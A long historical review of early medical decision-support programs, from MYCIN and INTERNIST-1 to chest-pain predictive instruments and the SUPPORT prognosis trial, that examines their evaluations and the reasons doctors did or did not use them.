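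In practice, specialists supplied the certainty factors themselves rather than calculating them from counted cases. Shortliffe and Buchanan had claimed that the Bayesian approach "becomes unworkable" in any realistic system. Wyatt cites the Leeds program, which used Bayes' theorem in ordinary hospitals, as a counterexample. It covered seven categories in one kind of patient, so it doesn't quite refute their claim. His better point is that an algorithm Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter published in 1988 can calculate exact probabilities in a network of related findings, even for a patient with several diseases. Researchers starting in 1990 therefore had much less need for certainty factors than Shortliffe and Buchanan had in 1975.

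### The test against specialists

MYCIN prescribed well despite the weaknesses of its arithmetic. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested it on ten patients with meningitis from a county hospital. A physician who did not know the program's methods chose difficult and varied cases and wrote a detailed summary of each. MYCIN prescribed from these summaries, as did five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow in the same field, a resident (a doctor in specialist training) and a medical student. The comparison also included the treatment each patient had actually received.

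Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions, so each prescriber received 80 ratings. The specialists did not know who had written the prescriptions, or that one prescriber was a computer.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases acceptable to a majority (five or more of the eight raters) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
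| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Five specialists, average | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN received the most acceptable ratings, with 52, while the best of the five specialists received 50. The ten prescribers differed significantly as a group, but this may be because the student and the resident scored low. With ten cases, the study is good evidence that MYCIN prescribed about as well as specialists, but weak evidence that it prescribed better.

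The raters also disagreed a great deal. For one patient with meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone, as did four of the raters. The other four wanted to add a second drug and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable. Specialists who prefer different drugs will mark each other down, so a score of 65% is less alarming than it sounds.

MYCIN's most useful advantage may have been that it recommended fewer unnecessary drugs. The doctors who had treated the patients never missed a treatable organism, but in eight cases they gave two or three drugs, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. Unnecessary antibiotics expose patients to side effects and further infections.

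### Why MYCIN never ran on the wards

This was a test of prescriptions on paper, and no doctor ever used MYCIN routinely. According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, the builders could have started a clinical trial with little extra work, but they "knew the program was likely to be unacceptable, for mundane reasons".

To use MYCIN, a doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a series of questions, many of them about laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. The program ran on a shared research machine, and when it was busy a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. Most physicians also seemed satisfied with how they chose antibiotics. The team had evidence that doctors in general prescribed antibiotics badly, but few individuals would have applied it to themselves.

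Other reasons had to do mainly with research. Two of the team's infectious disease experts were leaving Stanford, money to extend the rules was hard to find, and the computer scientists had become more interested in the program's flaws than in installing it. Active work stopped in late 1978. Over the next five years, a new group of antibiotics changed the treatment of many common infections, and MYCIN's rules went out of date. A hospital relying on MYCIN would have needed someone to keep rewriting its rules.

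The team chose its next problem to avoid these difficulties. ONCOCIN advised on chemotherapy for patients in cancer trials, and doctors at Stanford's oncology clinic began using it on a limited scale in May 1981. It replaced a form they had been filling in by hand. Using it took five to seven minutes and required half an hour of training, and doctors could enter data in any order and change the recommended treatment. But ONCOCIN mostly applied written trial protocols, so its acceptance is weak evidence that doctors would have welcomed help with diagnosis.

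### What physicians asked for

The Stanford team had long believed that doctors rejected statistical programs mainly because the programs could not explain their conclusions. In 1980 they surveyed physicians on the question, and Teach and Shortliffe (1981) report 146 physicians' answers in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*. Of the 146, 85 had signed up for a Stanford tutorial on artificial intelligence in medicine. The other 61 came from a sample of 149 Stanford faculty members and local physicians who had not registered for the tutorial.

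The questionnaire listed eight real or imagined uses of computers, from keeping medical records to replacing doctors in areas with too few of them. On average, respondents accepted 5.5 of the eight. They accepted aids to practice more readily than programs that would take over tasks doctors usually did themselves. Surgeons accepted fewer uses (4.4) than physicians in medical fields (6.0). Respondents did not expect computers to reduce the need for specialists or damage their own standing. Their main fears were government control, higher costs and patients who would blame the computer for mistakes.

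They also rated 15 possible requirements for a consultation program on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The table lists nine of them.

| The program should ... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its decisions on diagnosis and treatment | 1.42 |
| be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| make tests and treatments more cost-efficient | 0.85 |
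| display common sense | 0.75 |
| take little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
| never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

These doctors put explanation first and perfect accuracy close to last. They were willing to work with a program that was sometimes wrong, provided it gave its reasons and they didn't have to follow its answers. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would reject a program that gave advice dogmatically, even if it was very accurate.

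The survey is much better evidence of what doctors said than of what they would do. More than half of the sample had chosen to attend a course on the subject, and the people asking the questions were building programs that explained their reasoning. The low rating for "little effort" is also hard to reconcile with experience, since MYCIN's builders had shelved it mainly because it would have demanded too much effort, and users of the Leeds program complained about time. A doctor filling in a questionnaire may underestimate how much five extra minutes will matter during a busy shift, although the demand for access "at any time and place" partly covers this problem.

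### Reasons that a doctor can check

Explanation still matters for the clinician's role, even if it did not determine whether doctors used a program, because a doctor cannot check advice that comes without reasons. If MYCIN had replied only "streptococcus, 0.74", a doctor who disagreed could not have told whether it had relied on a contaminated sample or had taken account of something he had missed. Seeing the steps would have let him look for a mistake. A doctor who has the final decision but cannot see the program's reasoning has no good way of knowing when to overrule it.

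MYCIN had two main commands for explaining its reasoning. When the program asked a question, the doctor could type WHY to see which rule it was trying to apply. The doctor could also type HOW to see the rules that had led to a conclusion. Because the rules were in something close to English, the program could produce these answers fairly easily.

Displaying a rule does not always explain the reason for it, though. William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN, gave the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. A doctor who sees the rule learns that the child is too young but not that the drug can permanently stain growing teeth. The doctor needs to know this when an infection is dangerous and the alternatives are poor. Wyatt judged MYCIN's explanations inadequate for most purposes other than helping its programmers find errors.

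Teach and Shortliffe recommended explanations that were "understandable and persuasive", but a persuasive explanation of a wrong diagnosis may be worse for the patient than a bare number, because it gives the doctor more confidence in the error. An explanation helps the doctor check the advice only if it includes what the program assumed and left out, and only if the doctor knows enough medicine to notice a mistake. The Leeds printout offered a different protection by listing how often the program had been right before. That record could not show whether the program was right about this patient, but it could not easily mislead the doctor.

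### INTERNIST-1

MYCIN covered two kinds of infection, while the physician Jack Myers and the computer scientist Harry Pople, at the University of Pittsburgh, tried to build a program that covered all of internal medicine. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) describe the program in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*. It included more than 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings, and had taken 15 person-years of work. They estimated that it covered 70 to 75% of the major diagnoses in the field.

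For each disease, the team listed the findings that could occur and gave each two numbers. The "evoking strength", from 0 to 5, rated how strongly the finding should suggest the disease. The "frequency", from 1 to 5, rated how often patients with the disease had the finding. Each finding also had an "import", which rated how important it was to explain the finding in any patient. Myers and his students chose these numbers after reading the literature and consulting specialists, because counts from actual patients mostly did not exist.

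The program converted the ratings into points. A disease gained points for findings it could explain, and lost points for expected findings the patient lacked and for findings it could not explain. The example below uses the program's actual ratings for alcoholic hepatitis (inflammation of the liver caused by drinking) and an invented patient.

| Finding | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|
| History of alcoholism | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
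| Tenderness over the liver | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Jaundice | Evoking strength 1 | +4 |
| Mallory bodies (protein clumps in liver cells) | Evoking strength 3 | +20 |
| No fever | Frequency 4 | −15 |
| Another finding that the disease does not explain | Import 3 | −10 |
| Total | | +19 |

The total was useful only for comparing diseases, and INTERNIST-1 compared the leading disease only with its competitors, meaning diseases that would explain much the same findings. If two diseases together accounted for more findings than either did alone, the program treated them as possible companions rather than competitors. It accepted the leading disease once that disease was 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor, and otherwise asked more questions. After accepting a disease, it set aside the findings that the disease explained and started again on the rest, so it could diagnose several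 illnesses in one patient, which the Leeds program could not do.

The team tested INTERNIST-1 on published case conferences from Massachusetts General Hospital, in which an invited expert works through a difficult case before a pathologist reveals the diagnosis. The 19 cases included 43 major diagnoses. The team compared the program's performance with that of the hospital's clinicians and the invited experts.

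| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Invited experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, stated as definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, placed first among several possibilities | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Incorrect diagnoses offered | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The program found 58% of the diagnoses, the clinicians 65% and the experts 81%. This was impressive for a simple points system, as the journal had published these cases because they were hard. But the selection of cases favoured the program. The team rejected 23 of the 42 cases it looked at because the program's knowledge base lacked at least one of the major diagnoses, which the team said would make the test unfair. A doctor on a ward cannot exclude such patients in advance, and the Leeds team had counted them as failures in 1971.

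The most common fault, which occurred six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong disease. In one case INTERNIST-1 concluded that the patient had hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by liver failure, and attributed the patient's low blood potassium to it. Low potassium helps to cause encephalopathy, so the program should have looked for a separate cause of the low potassium. But it had already set the finding aside and could not retract a diagnosis once it had accepted one. INTERNIST-1 also double-counted related findings, as the Bayesian programs did. For example, bilirubin in the blood and in the urine each earned points, although one usually leads to the other.

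Miller and colleagues concluded that INTERNIST-1 was not reliable enough for clinical use. It could not represent the order in which symptoms appeared or reason about anatomy, and it evaluated one group of diseases at a time without an overview of the patient.

### The diagnosis of 1987

Schwartz had forecast in 1970 that computers would transform medicine. In 1987 he, Ramesh Patil and Peter Szolovits examined what had gone wrong. In their review, *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, they found different faults in the two kinds of program.

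Each rule in a program like MYCIN affects what the others do, even though the rules appear independent. Anyone adding a rule has to foresee how it will interact with all the rest, which soon becomes impossible as the program grows. Rules also record what experts do but not why. According to the review, such systems succeeded mostly outside medicine, in jobs such as finding faults on telephone lines, where the field is narrow and a missed fault is tolerable.

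Programs like INTERNIST-1 compared the patient with a stored profile of each disease. Real patients often don't fit a profile, because diseases vary in severity, change over time, alter each other's symptoms and respond to earlier treatment. The review proposed building in knowledge of how diseases cause their effects. A program could then detect that a patient had lost too little blood to account for his anaemia, and look for another cause. It could also use its chain of causes to explain its reasoning.

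That remedy also disappointed, partly because the causal programs of the time were very slow. A later paper, *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, describes diagnosis from first principles as impractical. Much of medicine is too poorly understood for even moderately accurate models, and the good models that exist, such as those of blood circulation, need more detailed data than doctors can collect from a patient.

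The 1987 review explains INTERNIST-1's failure better than MYCIN's. Within its narrow field, MYCIN reasoned about as well as specialists, but doctors had no convenient way to use it. Shortliffe and Clancey list seven things that the developers of a consultation program should show: that doctors need it, that it performs like an expert, that it is usable, that doctors accept it, that it changes how they manage patients, that patients benefit, and that it is worth the cost. They found that most developers had tested only for expert-level performance, and that remarkably few had shown that doctors needed their programs.

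### Against the Greek Oracle

The review did find a more modest use for INTERNIST-1's database. A doctor could look up a disease and see a number for how often each finding occurred, instead of the words textbooks used, such as "frequently" or "uncommonly". The Pittsburgh group developed this idea into Quick Medical Reference (QMR), which ran on a personal computer.

*The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, a 1990 editorial by Fred Masarie and Randolph Miller, who had worked on INTERNIST-1 as a student, criticized a model in which a doctor who cannot solve a case gives the program the data, answers its questions and waits for a diagnosis. They objected that this wastes the doctor's knowledge of the patient, some of which no list of findings can hold. They wanted clinicians to direct the program, using it for whatever part of the problem they found difficult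 and discarding suggestions that made no sense. With QMR, a doctor could ask which diseases would explain two puzzling findings together, or what else to look for if he suspected a particular disease, without entering the whole case.

Wyatt thought that systems like MYCIN patronised their users. The alternative Wyatt describes is a program that works forward from whatever data are available and takes them from the patient's electronic record where it can. ONCOCIN had already moved in this direction by letting doctors enter information in any order.

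The argument is strong for INTERNIST-1's typical mistakes, because a doctor steering the program could have noticed that low potassium needed its own explanation and directed the program to search for one. It is weaker for the doctor's own mistakes. A doctor convinced of the wrong diagnosis may ask only about that disease and get a list of its symptoms, whereas an oracle at least evaluates possibilities nobody asked about. Miller and Masarie's model depends on a clinician who can tell good suggestions from bad ones.

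### Tests of the later programs

In *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems* (1994), Berner and colleagues showed how much of this sorting doctors would have to do. They gave 105 difficult cases, based on real patients, to QMR and three other programs, Dxplain, Iliad and Meditel. Each program produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses, and a group of experts produced their own.

The programs listed the correct diagnosis in 52 to 71% of cases, depending on the program. Only 19 to 37% of the diagnoses on an average list were relevant, and on average each program listed fewer than half of the diagnoses that the experts had thought reasonable. But each program also added about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but accepted as relevant. Berner and colleagues recommended the programs for physicians who could use the relevant suggestions and ignore the rest.

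This supports Miller and Masarie, since a doctor who took such a list as a verdict would often be wrong. The experts recognised good suggestions, but the study didn't test whether ordinary doctors could do the same while working on cases with a program's help.

Friedman and colleagues ran that test in *Enhancement of Clinicians' Diagnostic Reasoning by Computer-Based Consultation* (1999). They recruited 216 faculty physicians, residents and final-year medical students, in equal numbers, from three academic medical centres that had not helped develop the programs. Each participant worked through nine of 36 difficult cases, first alone and then with either QMR or Iliad, and listed possible diagnoses both times.

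Students, residents and faculty listed the correct diagnosis in 39.5% of cases before they consulted the program and in 45.4% afterwards, or about one more case in every 17. Students improved the most.

The improvement was real but small, and part of it may have come from thinking about the case a second time, because each participant's answer was compared with their own earlier one. It is also a net figure, so it doesn't show how often, if ever, someone dropped a correct diagnosis after seeing the program's list. The participants had training beforehand and no patients waiting, so a doctor on a ward might gain less. Still, the students benefited most, which is evidence against the fear that inexperienced users would be lost among the irrelevant suggestions.

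By then there was evidence that computers helped doctors more with treatment and preventive care than with diagnosis. Wyatt cites a review of 68 randomised trials of decision support. Programs that advised on treatment or preventive care clearly improved practice in 33 of 45 trials, and programs for diagnosis did so in one of five. Five trials are too few to rule out a benefit from computer diagnosis. But when researchers gave physicians online access to the medical literature to help them manage patients, 41% of the physicians' searches concerned the choice of treatment and only 6% diagnosis.

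## What doctors did with computed probabilities for head injury, chest pain and serious illness

Between the 1970s and the 1990s, three research programmes gave doctors probabilities meant to help with three treatment decisions: how intensively to treat a patient in a coma, whether to put someone with chest pain in a coronary care unit, and how far to go in keeping a very ill patient alive. The doctors were free to ignore the probabilities, and the researchers recorded what the doctors did next.

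### Forecasts after a severe head injury

In the mid-1970s, the Glasgow neurosurgeons Bryan Jennett and Graham Teasdale set out to predict who would recover from a severe head injury. Because an unconscious patient can't describe symptoms, they graded three responses: opening the eyes, speaking and moving. These grades make up the Glasgow Coma Scale. Their predictions combined the depth and duration of the coma with the patient's age and signs of whether the brain stem was working. Knill-Jones, who had described the jaundice program, was one of their co-authors.

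In 1976 the group used 255 earlier cases to predict outcomes for 92 new patients, relying only on observations from the first 24 hours of coma. The predictions were reliable for most patients, but not for those who could have recovered and later developed complications. No patient did significantly better than predicted. Patients in the Netherlands with comparable comas had outcomes at three months very similar to those in Glasgow.

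A doctor thinking of stopping treatment most needs to know how often patients survive after a forecast of death. The Glasgow results were encouraging on this point, but they covered few patients. For example, if 40 of the 92 patients were forecast to die and all of them did, the true survival rate after such a forecast could still be as high as 7%.

Murray, Murray and colleagues (1986) wrote in *Assessing the performance and clinical impact of a computerized prognostic system* that early prediction "would have several uses". Doctors can use it to tell a family what to expect, and researchers testing a new treatment can use it to estimate how their patients would have done without it. These uses don't change the patient's care, but a forecast can also influence who gets intensive treatment.

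Members of the Glasgow group reported in *The Lancet* in 1993 that when neurosurgical units received computed predictions for patients with head injuries, those with better forecasts got more intensive treatment and those with the worst forecasts got less. This treatment included ventilation, drugs to reduce brain swelling and monitoring of the pressure inside the skull. *Burying our mistakes*, an article on uncertainty after brain injury, reports that in ordinary practice, too, patients whom doctors expect to do badly may not receive these treatments or neurosurgery.

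A later survey suggests that computed predictions can affect surgeons' treatment decisions without greatly changing their prognoses. In *Surgical decision making in the setting of severe traumatic brain injury*, neurosurgeons disagreed widely about the prognosis of hypothetical patients. Evidence-based risk predictions changed their estimates only modestly, but surgeons who saw them were less likely to recommend opening the skull to remove a blood clot. The effect on real patients may differ, because declining to operate is easier in a survey than in a hospital with the family waiting.

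Moving intensive care towards patients who can benefit from it may be sensible, especially when beds are scarce. But this depends on the forecasts being right, which is harder to check once doctors have acted on them.

### How a forecast can make itself come true

A prediction of death can be self-fulfilling. If doctors withdraw treatment because they expect a patient to die, the patient's death seems to confirm the prediction, even if the patient would have lived with treatment.

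Suppose a program gives each of 100 patients a 90% chance of dying, but only 80 would die if all of them had full treatment. Doctors then withdraw treatment from 60 of them, without being able to tell which patients would have recovered, and all 60 die.

| | Full treatment for all 100 | Treatment withdrawn from 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths forecast | 90 | 90 |
| Actual deaths | 80 | 92 |
| Survivors | 20 | 8 |

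The forecast overestimated deaths by ten, but after the withdrawals it appears to have slightly underestimated them. Twelve patients who would have survived have died, and the hospital's records don't identify them. If the program's builders add this group's outcomes to its database, the program will give the next group a 92% chance of dying.

It is hard to establish how often this happens. According to *Burying our mistakes*, as many as 70% of deaths after acute brain injury follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment. Such decisions are also strongly associated with a doctor's belief that the patient is unlikely to survive (for example, that the chance is less than 10%). That association would exist even if every forecast were right, so it shows only that the problem could be common.

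Doctors' unaided forecasts can also be self-fulfilling, and a doctor who has seen many deaths that resulted from such forecasts may grow more confident without good reason. A computer adds the risk that many hospitals will make the same mistake. But its forecasts are recorded, so researchers can compare them with outcomes in units that continue full treatment for longer. Checking only the patients who received full treatment is less reliable, because doctors may have continued treating those who looked most likely to live.

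Forecasts of death are more vulnerable to this problem than diagnoses. If a doctor sends home a patient with heart disease because the computed probability was low, the patient still has the disease, and a researcher who phones a month later can discover the mistake.

### Seven questions about chest pain

Emergency doctors must decide quickly whether chest pain comes from acute cardiac ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. The term covers heart attacks and unstable angina. A missed case can be fatal, but coronary care is expensive. At the rural Michigan hospital studied in Green and Smith's *Evaluation of Two Acute Cardiac Ischemia Decision-Support Tools* (1988), a coronary care bed cost $990 a day, compared with $597 for an ordinary bed with heart monitoring.

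In 1984 Pozen and colleagues published an instrument that calculates the probability of ischaemia from seven yes-or-no items. Four come from the patient's history and three from the electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. Green and Smith give the formula:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-7.5698 + \sum_{i=1}^{7} b_i x_i\right)}$$

Medical Algorithms' *Revised instrument of Pozen et al* scores each item $x_i$ as 1 if it is present and 2 if it is absent. In the equivalent odds form, a patient with none of the seven items has odds of about 1 to 24, or a probability of 4%, and each item present multiplies the odds by a fixed amount.

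| Item | Weight $b_i$ | Multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Pain or pressure in the chest or left arm | 0.9988 | 2.7 |
| Chest pain is the most important complaint | 0.7145 | 2.0 |
| Previous heart attack | 0.4187 | 1.5 |
| Has used nitroglycerin for chest pain | 0.5091 | 1.7 |
| ST segment of the ECG raised or lowered by at least 1 mm | 0.7682 | 2.2 |
| ST segment straightened | 0.8321 | 2.3 |
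| T wave of the ECG inverted or unusually tall | 1.1278 | 3.1 |

A patient whose main complaint is chest pain, with no other items, has a probability of 19%. An inverted T wave would raise it to 42%, and all seven items together give 90%. Logistic regression fits all the weights together, using data from past patients, so overlapping findings tend to get smaller weights than in a simple Bayesian program.

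In Pozen's trial, a research assistant worked out the probability on a programmable calculator and gave it to the doctor. Coronary care admissions among patients without acute ischaemia fell by 30%, and these patients' share of the unit's admissions fell from 44% to 33%.

In *Predictive Instrument to Improve Coronary-Care-Unit Admission Practices* (1984), a letter to the journal, an emergency physician was uneasy about the patients whom doctors had sent home. The rate of missed diagnoses was 2.5% in the control period and 3.3% with the instrument. Applied to the 1,288 patients in the experimental group, that difference came to about ten more people sent home with heart attacks.

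Ten is probably too many, because a false-negative rate normally counts missed cases as a share of a smaller group, such as patients whom doctors judged free of the disease. The cases could also include unstable angina as well as heart attacks. In groups of this size, a difference of 0.8 percentage points could easily be due to chance. But the trial could not rule out a small increase in missed cases, and the harm from a few missed heart attacks could outweigh the benefit of saving many beds.

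*How did the acute ischemic heart disease predictive instrument reduce unnecessary coronary care unit admissions?* (1988) investigated why the computed probability had changed doctors' decisions. In this follow-up study, 86 physicians estimated the probability of ischaemia in three written cases and decided whether to admit each patient to coronary care.

| Case | Physicians' average estimate | Instrument |
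|---|---|---|
| Low probability | 46% | 19% |
| Medium probability | 54% | 58% |
| High probability | 82% | 78% |

The doctors overestimated the risk only in the first case. They considered not admitting a patient to coronary care only when their own estimate was between about 10% and 30%. A doctor who had estimated 46% could therefore, on seeing a calculated 19%, lower that estimate into the range where a less intensive bed seemed acceptable. This plausibly explains how the instrument worked, but the doctors saw only one case of each kind, and the study did not test whether they would have believed the 19%.

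### When nobody brought the number

Pozen's group hoped that general use of the predictive instrument would prevent 250,000 unnecessary coronary care admissions a year in the United States. Corey and Merenstein thought this needed testing in a hospital without a visible research team (*Applying the Acute Ischemic Heart Disease Predictive Instrument*, 1987). They chose a 250-bed community hospital in Pittsburgh, where nurses asked about the patient's history while doctors read the ECG and looked up the probability on a worksheet.

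In the first phase, a randomised trial, staff enrolled 58 of 462 eligible patients (12.6%). The researchers then removed the consent forms and random assignment, left the worksheets in a dispenser and visited once a week. This made the instrument easier to use, but doctors used it for only two of the next 71 eligible patients (2.8%).

The calculation took 30 to 60 seconds. In interviews, only one of the six physicians who had used the tool most considered the time a problem. None of the six thought they learned anything new from the probability, and none wanted to keep using the tool. They gave it up because they saw no use for it, whereas time had been a frequent complaint about the Leeds program, which was much slower.

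Their view is hard to reconcile with the average estimate of the 86 physicians, which for a low-risk patient was more than twice the instrument's. But a doctor who has already decided to admit a patient may read 19% as confirmation that the case is uncertain. Corey and Merenstein also calculated that the improvement in Pozen's trial changed the decision for only one patient in 16. The doctor would not know which patient that was, because an avoided admission looks like any other uneventful discharge.

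The instrument's mistakes, on the other hand, were easy to see. Physicians complained that a patient with an obvious heart attack on the ECG could get the same probability as one with an old, harmless-looking abnormality. The formula gives an ST change of 1 mm the same weight as a much larger one. If the patient's only other items are the two about pain, the result is 33% either way, and a doctor who sees that figure for an obvious heart attack has good reason to trust the next result less. Medical Algorithms words the sixth item to include ST changes of at least 1 mm as well, which raises the same patient's result to 54%.

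The effect on admissions in Pittsburgh was unclear. In the intermediate care unit, the share of admitted patients whose initial diagnosis of ischaemia proved wrong fell from 71% to zero, but only 16 patients were involved. In the coronary care unit, the share rose from 18% to 45%, which could have been chance. Across all monitored beds, it fell from 39% to 25%, but the change was far from statistically significant (p = 0.74).

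In a commentary printed with the study, Stephen Gehlbach blamed doctors more than the instrument. He argued that they overrated their own intuition and felt threatened by a technology that competed with their thinking. He also observed that they would much rather admit too many patients than miss a heart attack, while the advice from most decision tools was to do less.

Doctors with that preference may still understand the number. A doctor who thinks a missed heart attack is far worse than an unnecessary admission has a low treatment threshold, and may fully accept a calculated probability of 19% and still admit the patient. In Green and Smith's study, seven of the 68 patients with probabilities below 50% had a heart attack, so the results would not have justified sending everyone in that group home. Green and Smith considered most such patients safe in a monitored bed outside coronary care,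 because any who needed more care could be identified on admission.

Researchers from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston got a similar response in a university emergency department. They attached a previously tested chest pain rule to the back of the patient data forms and let doctors choose whether to use it. The 68 doctors reported looking at it for 115 of 252 patients (46%) and said it changed one decision. Doctors with more training used it less. Those who disregarded the rule mostly said they were confident without it or had no time.

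Doctors consulted the rule 115 times and only one decision changed, which suggests that its position on the back of a form was not the main problem. Doctors may not notice or admit that a rule has influenced them, so admission rates are a useful check. *Making decisions about admitting patients* (1997) describes a prospective study in which Lee and colleagues tested another chest pain tool, the Goldman protocol, and also found no significant change in admissions to hospital or coronary care.

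### Printing the probability on the electrocardiogram

The designers of Pozen's instrument responded by changing both the formula and how doctors received its result. *A tool for judging coronary care unit admission appropriateness* (1991) describes a new version, the ACI-TIPI, which reviewers could also use afterwards to judge whether an admission had been appropriate. A computerised ECG machine calculated the probability and printed it at the top of the tracing, which the doctor had to look at anyway. The researchers said in their grant proposal for a trial, available on Grantome, that this made the instrument "much more attractive for use in the busy clinical setting".

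Selker and colleagues (1998), in *Use of the acute cardiac ischemia time-insensitive predictive instrument (ACI-TIPI)*, tested the printed probability on 10,689 patients in ten emergency departments. The results depended on the types of beds a hospital had and who made the decision.

| Patients | Where they went | Without the probability | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ischaemia, hospitals with large coronary care units and relatively few telemetry beds | Coronary care | 15% | 12% |
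| | Home | 49% | 52% |
| No ischaemia, seen by unsupervised residents | Coronary care | 14% | 10% |
| | Telemetry (a monitored bed) | 39% | 31% |
| | Home | 45% | 56% |
| Stable angina, hospitals with large telemetry units | Telemetry | 68% | 59% |
| | Home | 10% | 21% |

Doctors sent 96% of patients who had a heart attack or unstable angina to coronary care or telemetry, whether or not they had the computed probability. This is better evidence of safety than the disputed 1984 figures, and the instrument did not simply make doctors more willing to send people home.

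The evidence that it reduced unnecessary admissions is less consistent. The change in the table's first group was small and could have been due to chance (p = 0.09). The change for unsupervised residents was much larger and statistically stronger (p = 0.008), though a trial that compares several groups is more likely to find a large effect in one of them by chance. A benefit for these residents is plausible because they have less experience to weigh against the computed probability and nobody at hand to ask. Selker and colleagues estimated that wide use could prevent more than 200,000 unnecessary hospitalisations a year, assuming that other hospitals would respond in the same way.

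*Triage and Diagnosis of Chest Pain in Rural Hospitals* (Westfall, Van Vorst and colleagues, 2006) reports a trial in which ten hospitals and a clinic in rural Colorado switched the printed probability on and off in alternate months. The probability did not increase the share of patients without acute ischaemia whom doctors sent home, which was 53.2% without it and 51.2% with it. Diagnostic accuracy for heart attacks was 86.8% without the probability and 89.0% with it (p = 0.15). Doctors sent home 5.2% of patients with acute ischaemia without the probability and 3.0% with it, but these percentages represent only about ten patients in total.

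Part of the explanation was that the newer machines printed the probability on a second copy of the ECG, which doctors sometimes did not see, and that staff could skip the calculation. The decision was also different. These hospitals had little or no intensive care and no resident cardiologists, so doctors often had to decide whether to transfer a patient to a city hospital 50 to 180 miles away. Westfall and colleagues point out that no guidelines existed for that choice. In Selker's hospitals, a low probability of ischaemia was a reason to avoid coronary care, but a rural doctor could not tell from it whether a long ambulance journey was worthwhile.

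### Survival estimates in SUPPORT

The third programme, usually known as SUPPORT, enrolled 9,105 adults with life-threatening illnesses at five American teaching hospitals, and 47% of them died within six months. *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (1995) reported its results.

For the first two years the researchers observed 4,301 patients without intervening, and found serious problems. Only 47% of patients who preferred to avoid cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) had a physician who knew this. Doctors wrote 46% of do-not-resuscitate orders within two days of death. Of the patients who died, 38% had spent at least ten days in intensive care. Families reported that half of the conscious patients who died in hospital had been in moderate to severe pain at least half the time.

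The researchers thought that better information would help. They used data from the first phase to build a model that estimated a patient's chance of survival over 180 days (Knaus, Harrell and colleagues, *The SUPPORT Prognostic Model*, 1995). Zhong and Lynn (*Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer*) describe the model as accurate and well calibrated when tested on 4,028 later patients.

The second phase was a trial with 4,804 new patients, in which the researchers randomised physicians by specialty group. The intervention group received the survival estimates, along with forecasts of disability at two months and of how the patient would fare after CPR. A specially trained nurse also talked to patients and families about what they wanted, explained likely outcomes and encouraged doctors to attend to pain and future care.

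None of the five targeted outcomes clearly improved. In the table, a ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups.

| Outcome | Adjusted ratio, intervention to control | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Incidence or timing of do-not-resuscitate orders | 1.02 | 0.90 to 1.15 |
| Physician knew that the patient did not want resuscitation | 1.22 | 0.99 to 1.49 |
| Days in intensive care, on a ventilator or comatose before death | 0.97 | 0.87 to 1.07 |
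| Level of reported pain | 1.15 | 1.00 to 1.33 |
| Use of hospital resources | 1.05 | 0.99 to 1.12 |

The intervention is unlikely to have substantially reduced intensive care or hospital costs, because a trial this large would probably have detected such a reduction. Physicians may have become somewhat more aware of their patients' wishes, but pain seems, if anything, to have been slightly worse. In the intervention group, 40% of patients discussed CPR with their doctors, compared with 37% in the control group.

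Commentators disagreed about why the intervention failed. Moskowitz and Nelson (1995), in *The Best Laid Plans*, asked whether the intervention was faulty, physicians were too unwilling to change, or the assumptions behind the approach were wrong. Lynn, DeVries and colleagues (2000), in *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention*, sorted the published explanations into 11 groups. Critics had suggested, for example, that doctors too readily ignored the nurses, that the intervention was too polite, that it presented information badly and that it began too late in the illness. Lynn and colleagues examined ten of the groups and judged each inadequate to explain the failure.

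Lynn had helped to design the survival model, so this was partly a defence of her own project. An explanation that does not account for the whole failure could still account for part of it, and some of the weaknesses could have made others worse. For instance, if the reports reached doctors late, a polite nurse would have had even less chance of changing a decision.

*Description of the SUPPORT Intervention* (Murphy, Kreling and colleagues, 2000) concluded that the researchers had implemented the programme "vigorously and completely". On the third day, the survival forecasts reached the medical team on time in 83% of cases. But in the first week, the patient's own preferences were unavailable in 56% of cases and arrived on time in only 39% of the rest, so doctors had a timely report of what the patient wanted in about 17% of cases. The nurses averaged 3.5 contacts with physicians, 8.5 with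 patients and 11.7 with other staff.

These gaps matter because a survival estimate is of little use in choosing treatment without the patient's preferences. Almost half of the patients died within six months, so a well-calibrated model would have given an average chance of surviving that long of about 53%. One patient might accept weeks on a ventilator for that chance, while another might want to go home. According to *Findings from the SUPPORT Study* (2008), prognoses stayed ambiguous even very close to death, so waiting for a clear one would often have meant waiting too long.

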